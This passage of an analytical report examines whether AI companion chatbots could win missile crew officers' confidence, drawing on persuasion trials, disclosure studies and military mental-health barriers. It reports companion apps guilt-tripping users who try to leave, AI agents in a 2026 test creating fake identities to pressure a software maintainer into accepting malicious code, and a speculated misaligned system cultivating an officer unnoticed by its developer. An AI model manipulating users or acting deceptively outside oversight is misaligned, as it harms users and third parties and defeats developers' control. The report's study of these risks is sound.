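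An average can also hide large effects on a few people. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. It is hard to tell these cases apart in an experiment, because nobody can observe what the same person would have thought without the conversation. The average is what matters in an election, but not to an outsider who needs only one officer. A small average effect is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, though it doesn't show that any officer is that easily persuaded.

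The persuasion results make neglect the most plausible outcome, because an officer who had come to think his work was pointless might check things less carefully. This is a guess, since none of the trials measured how well people did their jobs afterward. That would be fairly easy to study in a less sensitive occupation.

Researchers could not ethically ask people to commit a crime, so experiments are unlikely to close the rest of the gap. The direct evidence that a correspondent can cause a serious breach comes from cases like Slater's, which have no comparison group.

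### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

In most of these studies the chatbot followed a researcher's instructions. Many commercial companion apps earn money from advertising and subscriptions, which gives the companies behind them a reason to hold users' attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had an AI play the user in 200 short conversations with each app and say goodbye, then classified the apps' replies.

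Five of the apps sometimes responded with emotional pressure, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something left unsaid or ignoring the goodbye. The share of such replies ranged from 13.5 percent at Chai to 59 percent at PolyBuzz, and averaged 37 percent across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for well-being, and none of its 200 replies applied pressure. The average across all six is 31 percent. Flourish's result suggests that the pressure comes from how companies design their products, and that companion apps can work without it.

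To test whether the pressure works, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five kinds of manipulative message. People who got the polite farewell stayed for 16 more seconds on average. A hint at something left unsaid kept people for 98 seconds and raised the number of messages they sent from 0.2 to 3.6. The other four kinds of manipulative message kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

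De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but it amounts to less than a minute and a half of extra conversation. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the hint, and anger for some of the extra messages after other replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. In another experiment, these tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

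The null result for guilt may not hold for established relationships. The participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who had confided in a companion for a year might find it much harder to leave. The experiment also didn't compare different kinds of people, only different replies, so it gives no evidence that lonely users are easier to keep in a conversation. It does show that people will keep talking to a chatbot for a little while when they would rather stop.

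An AI system can also put pressure on someone who never chose to talk to it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that in July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test created fake online identities to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test with some safety filters disabled but had not sanctioned this behavior, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The incident is therefore evidence of what such systems may attempt under permissive conditions, but not of how lonely or resentful people would respond.

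## Whether an AI companion could reach and win the confidence of missile crews

An AI companion could reach missileers fairly easily, because they can use personal phones almost everywhere except the capsule. Whether they would trust it is less clear, because no survey seems to have asked missileers if they confide in chatbots. The available evidence comes from other service members, who often hide distress from the military, and from civilians of similar age, many of whom already take personal problems to a chatbot.

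### When contact could happen

The ban on devices in the capsule covers anything that emits a signal. A lieutenant at Warren who owns a pair of Bluetooth sneakers told Jean that even those are banned.

Crews have a government internet connection underground, called NetLink. The Air Force first tried it in one of Minot's capsules in 2006, hoping that officers would use it for degree courses, performance reports and email, according to Myers' *Missileers receive new computer capabilities*. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Operations* (2018) describes NetLink as a system for official business that also "contributes to the morale" of the crew. These rules predate ChatGPT by four years, and their section on NetLink does not mention chatbots. An officer is unlikely to look for a private conversation on a government network.

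Personal devices work above ground. In December 2014 Global Strike Command announced recreational Wi-Fi at all 45 missile alert facilities, the buildings above the capsules. Dickey, in *AFGSC launches MAF Wi-Fi*, reports that the Wi-Fi was the commander's top quality-of-life priority because people spent three or four days at a time without a phone signal. At first it probably helped guards and cooks more than missileers, who mostly drove out for a single alert. Many missileers now go out for a week and take turns below with a second crew, so the Wi-Fi matters more to them.

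If two crews split a week evenly, each officer spends 84 hours underground. If he is in the field one week in three, that is a sixth of his time, compared with about a quarter under the old schedule of eight alerts a month. The longer trips also shorten the time between confinement and outside contact. An officer can go from the console to his own phone in minutes, whereas after a single alert he drove home with his crew partner. This would matter if confinement made people easier to influence and the effect took a while to wear off.

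### Chatbots at work and off duty

The Defense Department encourages its people to use chatbots. It opened its platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce to use AI every day and wrote that "it should be your teammate", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

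These figures show that chatbots have become familiar in the military, but not that anyone confides in them. The department offers ChatGPT Mil for work with sensitive but unclassified information, as Oliverio (2026) explains in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. An officer worried about his certification would be unwise to tell his employer's software that his marriage is failing, and most officers would probably realize that.

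Private use is more relevant, but the best figures on it cover civilians. In a 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, 27 percent of American adults and almost 40 percent of those under 50 said they took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, according to Newsday. The category is broad enough to include people looking for entertainment.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports a survey of young Americans on a narrower question, whether they had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Nineteen percent had, and 63 percent of them, or about one in eight of all respondents, had told nobody. The share who had asked was 24 percent among those aged 18 to 21, who are a few years younger than most missileers. One in eight of a crew force of nearly 500 would be about 60 officers. The true number could be lower, because the Air Force screens missileers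 for mental health problems, or higher, because missileers with such problems have more reason to hide them.

### What officials have warned about

Most official warnings concern foreign software or foreign strangers. ClearanceJobs reported that in early 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in any capacity. In November 2025 the Army's intelligence chief, General Anthony Hale, warned soldiers about foreign approaches online. In a 2026 memo, Navy Secretary John Phelan wrote that hostile "cyber actors" were trying to "psychologically influence" service members, according to Raw Story's *US troops warned against using dating apps amid 'psychological influence' campaign*. This advice would help a missileer who met an AI posing as a woman on a dating site, but it is less clearly relevant to an American companion app openly presented as software.

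Guidance on companions themselves is newer. In July 2023 an opinion piece in Scientific American complained that chatbot users had no counterintelligence guidelines. ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026) reports that by May 2026 questions about AI apps were coming up in the intelligence agencies' clearance cases. It says that using a companion does not in itself disqualify anyone, but that excessive reliance on one is a concern.

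Security officials have good reason to ask about AI companions, but the questions could backfire. An officer who expects a reviewer to hold a companion against him has a motive to hide it, and then nobody else will be able to notice if the conversations become strange.

### Why a private confidant might appeal

A missileer who tells an Air Force doctor that he is not coping may be suspended under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), but a chatbot has no duty to inform his commander. People in the RAND focus groups described avoiding care because they might be suspended.

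Avoiding care is common well beyond the missile force. *A Large-Scale Survey of Barriers and Attractors to Mental Healthcare Utilization* (2025), a study of Air Force and Space Force personnel, notes that most active-duty members who report mental health problems do not seek services. RAND research described by Task & Purpose, a military news site, found that more than half of troops who consider treatment fear that promotion boards or future employers will see their records. It also found that worries about confidentiality keep people from reporting warning signs such as mistakes at work, which is the information the PRP depends on.

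The fear may be exaggerated. Task & Purpose also describes a 2022 study of Air Force and Marine Corps personnel under a heading about "no risk" for most people who seek treatment. But a missileer decides whether to see a counselor based on what he expects to happen, and he is more likely to hear about the colleague who lost his certification than about those who kept theirs.

None of these studies looks separately at people certified under the PRP. Military pilots are a useful comparison because a doctor can take them off duty too. In a 2023 review, 190 of 264 pilots (72 percent) reported avoiding health care, and 111 had misrepresented or withheld something on a health questionnaire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ramstein Airmen Work Together to Change ‘Lie to Fly’ Culture*. But pilots generally love to fly, while many missileers have worked hard to get out of alerts. A missileer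 may therefore mind being taken off duty less than a pilot would, and worry more about his reputation or the colleague who has to cover for him.

Air Force nursing staff, who have no launch duties, worry that seeking care would make their unit lose confidence in them and hurt their careers, according to earlier findings summarized by Hernandez, Morgan and Parshall (2016) in *Resilience, Stress, Stigma, and Barriers to Mental Healthcare*. *Avoidance of Mental Health Utilization and Reporting of Symptoms*, a doctoral project on Air Force personnel by Bright, Hopkins-Smith and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference between combat and non-combat personnel in their willingness to disclose symptoms. Missileers probably have somewhat more reason than most to want a listener outside the Air Force, but many others have reason to want one too.

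### What service members told a virtual interviewer

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct evidence that service members will tell a machine what they hide from the military. The participants were members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. They answered three yes-or-no questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) twice, once on the official health form, which goes into their record, and once on an anonymous version. They also talked to a virtual human, an animated character on a screen that began with small talk, asked about the same symptoms aloud, nodded at suitable moments and expressed sympathy.

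The 24 people with complete data reported, in total, about 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymous form and 19 to the virtual interviewer. They reported significantly more to the interviewer than on either form, but the difference between the forms was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues concluded that rapport encourages disclosure beyond what anonymity achieves.

That conclusion is plausible, but other differences in the study could explain the result. The forms asked yes-or-no questions, while the interviewer used different wording and asked people to describe their experiences. The interview also always came after the anonymous form, so people had had time to think about the questions.

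A second study, of 126 current and former service members, used the interviewer's wording on the anonymous form as well. The difference shrank considerably.

| Group | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard members back from Afghanistan (24) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Current and former service members (126) | – | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| – with milder symptoms (64) | – | 0.17 | 0.53 |
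| – with more severe symptoms (62) | – | 1.95 | 1.92 |

*Average number of PTSD symptoms reported, out of three.*

The overall difference in the second study could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it was clear only among people who had scored low on a separate PTSD checklist. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer may detect people who conceal their symptoms on paper. That may be partly right, but people who report few symptoms on one questionnaire tend to report few on another, so grouping people by checklist score would make the interviewer look better in this group even if nobody was hiding anything.

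The second sample also consisted mostly of veterans. The margins of error imply that fewer than 20 of the 126 were on active duty. They admitted to far fewer symptoms than the veterans did, no matter who asked. A missileer whose career is at stake might be similarly guarded.

These experiments predate modern chatbots, which can hold a much freer conversation. But the researchers had promised to keep the answers confidential, a promise that a companion app may not make or keep. Patients are also free to share their own PTSD symptoms, so someone's willingness to tell a machine about his nightmares doesn't show that he would tell it anything about his work.

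An earlier study by the same group may be more relevant to AI companions. People disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they believed it was fully automatic than when they believed a person was operating it. If this holds for companion apps, an officer might tell a chatbot things he would keep from a human stranger because he believes, often wrongly, that nobody is listening. Specialists quoted in CALO News' *What AI Companions Mean for National Security* warn that many users mistakenly assume their conversations are safe.

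### How a chatbot could make a missileer safer

The same willingness to talk to an AI companion could protect a missileer from outside influence. If loneliness makes people more open to strangers, relieving it should reduce that openness. Trials show that a companion can relieve loneliness for a short time. An officer who complains about his commander to a chatbot may also have less need to complain to someone he met online.

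A chatbot can also encourage people to get help. In the MedicalResearch.com interview *Virtual Human Interviewers May Help Armed Services Members Open Up About PTSD*, one of the researchers behind the virtual interviewer suggested that it could privately tell returning troops they were at risk, so that they might seek care without a mark on their military record. *Clinical Virtual Reality tools* describes SimCoach, an online character that researchers built for service members and veterans who feared the stigma of seeing a clinician. It asked anonymous questions, gave basic advice and helped users find a clinician if they wanted one.

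*I once made my VA therapist cry* (Elliott, 2026) gives the account of a veteran who began talking to a chatbot for diversion and ended up confessing things seen and done in Iraq. One grateful user's account does not show what usually happens. But in the survey of young Americans, 28 percent of those who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19 percent overall. This suggests that chatbots are not simply replacing professional care, although the survey cannot show whether they lead anyone to it.

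An ordinary chatbot is probably harmless or mildly helpful for most missileers. The benefits are weaker for someone who uses a companion heavily and sees less of his friends. They also depend on the chatbot not working against him, so it matters who controls it and why.

### A commercial app, a hostile state and a misaligned system

Commercial companions have harmed users, though no known case involves a missileer. FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in 2025 over concerns including emotional dependency and deceptive design, and that the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot drew national attention. Experiments have also shown that some apps pressure users to stay when they try to leave.

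A missileer might tell an AI companion something about his work, his colleagues or himself, and the company would store it. That is a more realistic danger than the company getting him to neglect his duties, because a company that wants his subscription has no interest in doing so. GAO warns that criminals can steal the data that military personnel generate and that brokers anywhere in the world can sell it.

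A hostile state could obtain those records or run its own companion. FDD, a Washington national security research institute, argues that the government should investigate whether foreign powers could use companion apps for influence or radicalization. Its brief cites no case of a foreign power doing so. States have long recruited people by other means. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, received seven years in prison in April 2025 for conspiring to pass military secrets to someone he believed had ties to the Chinese government. The Attorney General said he did it "for a payout".

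David Slater's correspondent on a dating site, whose identity is not publicly known, offered him affection. An AI could write such messages, and fraud operations already use AI this way, so a state could probably automate much of the work and approach many people at once more cheaply. But a state that had identified a useful missileer might still prefer to assign him a skilled human handler, especially when it was ready to ask him for something.

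The least documented possibility is a misaligned system acting on its own. The closest case is the July 2026 cybersecurity test, in which the AI agents sought a specific favor from a stranger and did not try to befriend him over weeks. To cultivate a missileer, a system would need to know or guess his job, pursue a plan across many conversations without its developer noticing, and have some use for what one officer can do. Current models may be capable of some of this, but there is no public record of any system trying it.

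The military's precautions match this record fairly well, since they focus on foreign contacts. They would be much less useful against a misaligned American model, because neither the app's ownership nor its location would look suspicious, and even the company running it might not know anything was wrong.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Confidential care would address the main reason for hiding distress. The 2021 Brandon Act provides for confidential mental health referrals, according to Military Families' *Does mental health care risk a military career*. Officials say the law is meant to reduce stigma, but that is not evidence that it has. Lucas and colleagues discuss a 2011 study that gives some evidence that confidentiality encourages disclosure. Soldiers in the study reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms on an anonymous form as on the official one. However,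 about half of them had volunteered for the anonymous form, and they may have had more to report.

The Air Force cannot offer missile crews complete confidentiality, because it needs to know when someone on alert is unfit. It could instead let officers seek care without automatically losing their duties, and suspend them only if a clinician sees a specific danger. The 2014 reforms moved in this direction. The Air Force could test such a rule by introducing it at one wing before the others and counting how many missileers come forward.

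Making it easy to report odd contacts has had mixed results. In *Army's Top Spy Warns of Growing Threat*, the U.S. Army asks soldiers who think someone is targeting them to report it within 24 hours, by phone or online. General Carey reported the women he met in Moscow, but only after he got home, and dozens of officers at Malmstrom kept quiet about the cheating. People seem more willing to report a stranger than a friend, and a companion app they have used for months will feel more like a friend.

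Missileers also have little guidance on what to report about a chatbot. A request for information about a missileer's work should obviously be reported. A rule that covered such requests and promised that using the app would not itself count against him would be easy to adopt. Without that promise, he could not warn anyone about the companion without admitting to something that might count against him.

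Peer support is promising because it offers the company a lonely officer would otherwise look for elsewhere. Peers did better than an AI companion in the texting study, but those peers were not colleagues with a duty to report each other's problems. A missile crew member who hears about a friend's drinking is supposed to tell a superior, so peer support has some of the same difficulty as seeing a doctor. It would work best if crews trusted that a report would lead to help.

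Rules on apps are the easiest safeguard to announce. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, has proposed banning companions from countries such as China and Russia and requiring app stores to show where companions were developed. FDD has proposed that the trade commission share what it learns about companion apps with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. China requires companies to limit features that encourage emotional dependency, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or changed their companions to comply. But the Chinese rules protect only users in China, so the same companies can sell a less restricted product abroad.

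A ban on foreign apps would close the most obvious route for a hostile state, but it would not protect data that an American app collects and someone later steals or sells. In a letter described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*, members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had not even switched off a feature on its own phones that shares users' data with advertisers. A ban on all companions would be hard to enforce on personal phones and would probably lead some crew members to use them secretly. Design rules for companions look more promising, since at least one app lets users say goodbye without pressuring them to stay.
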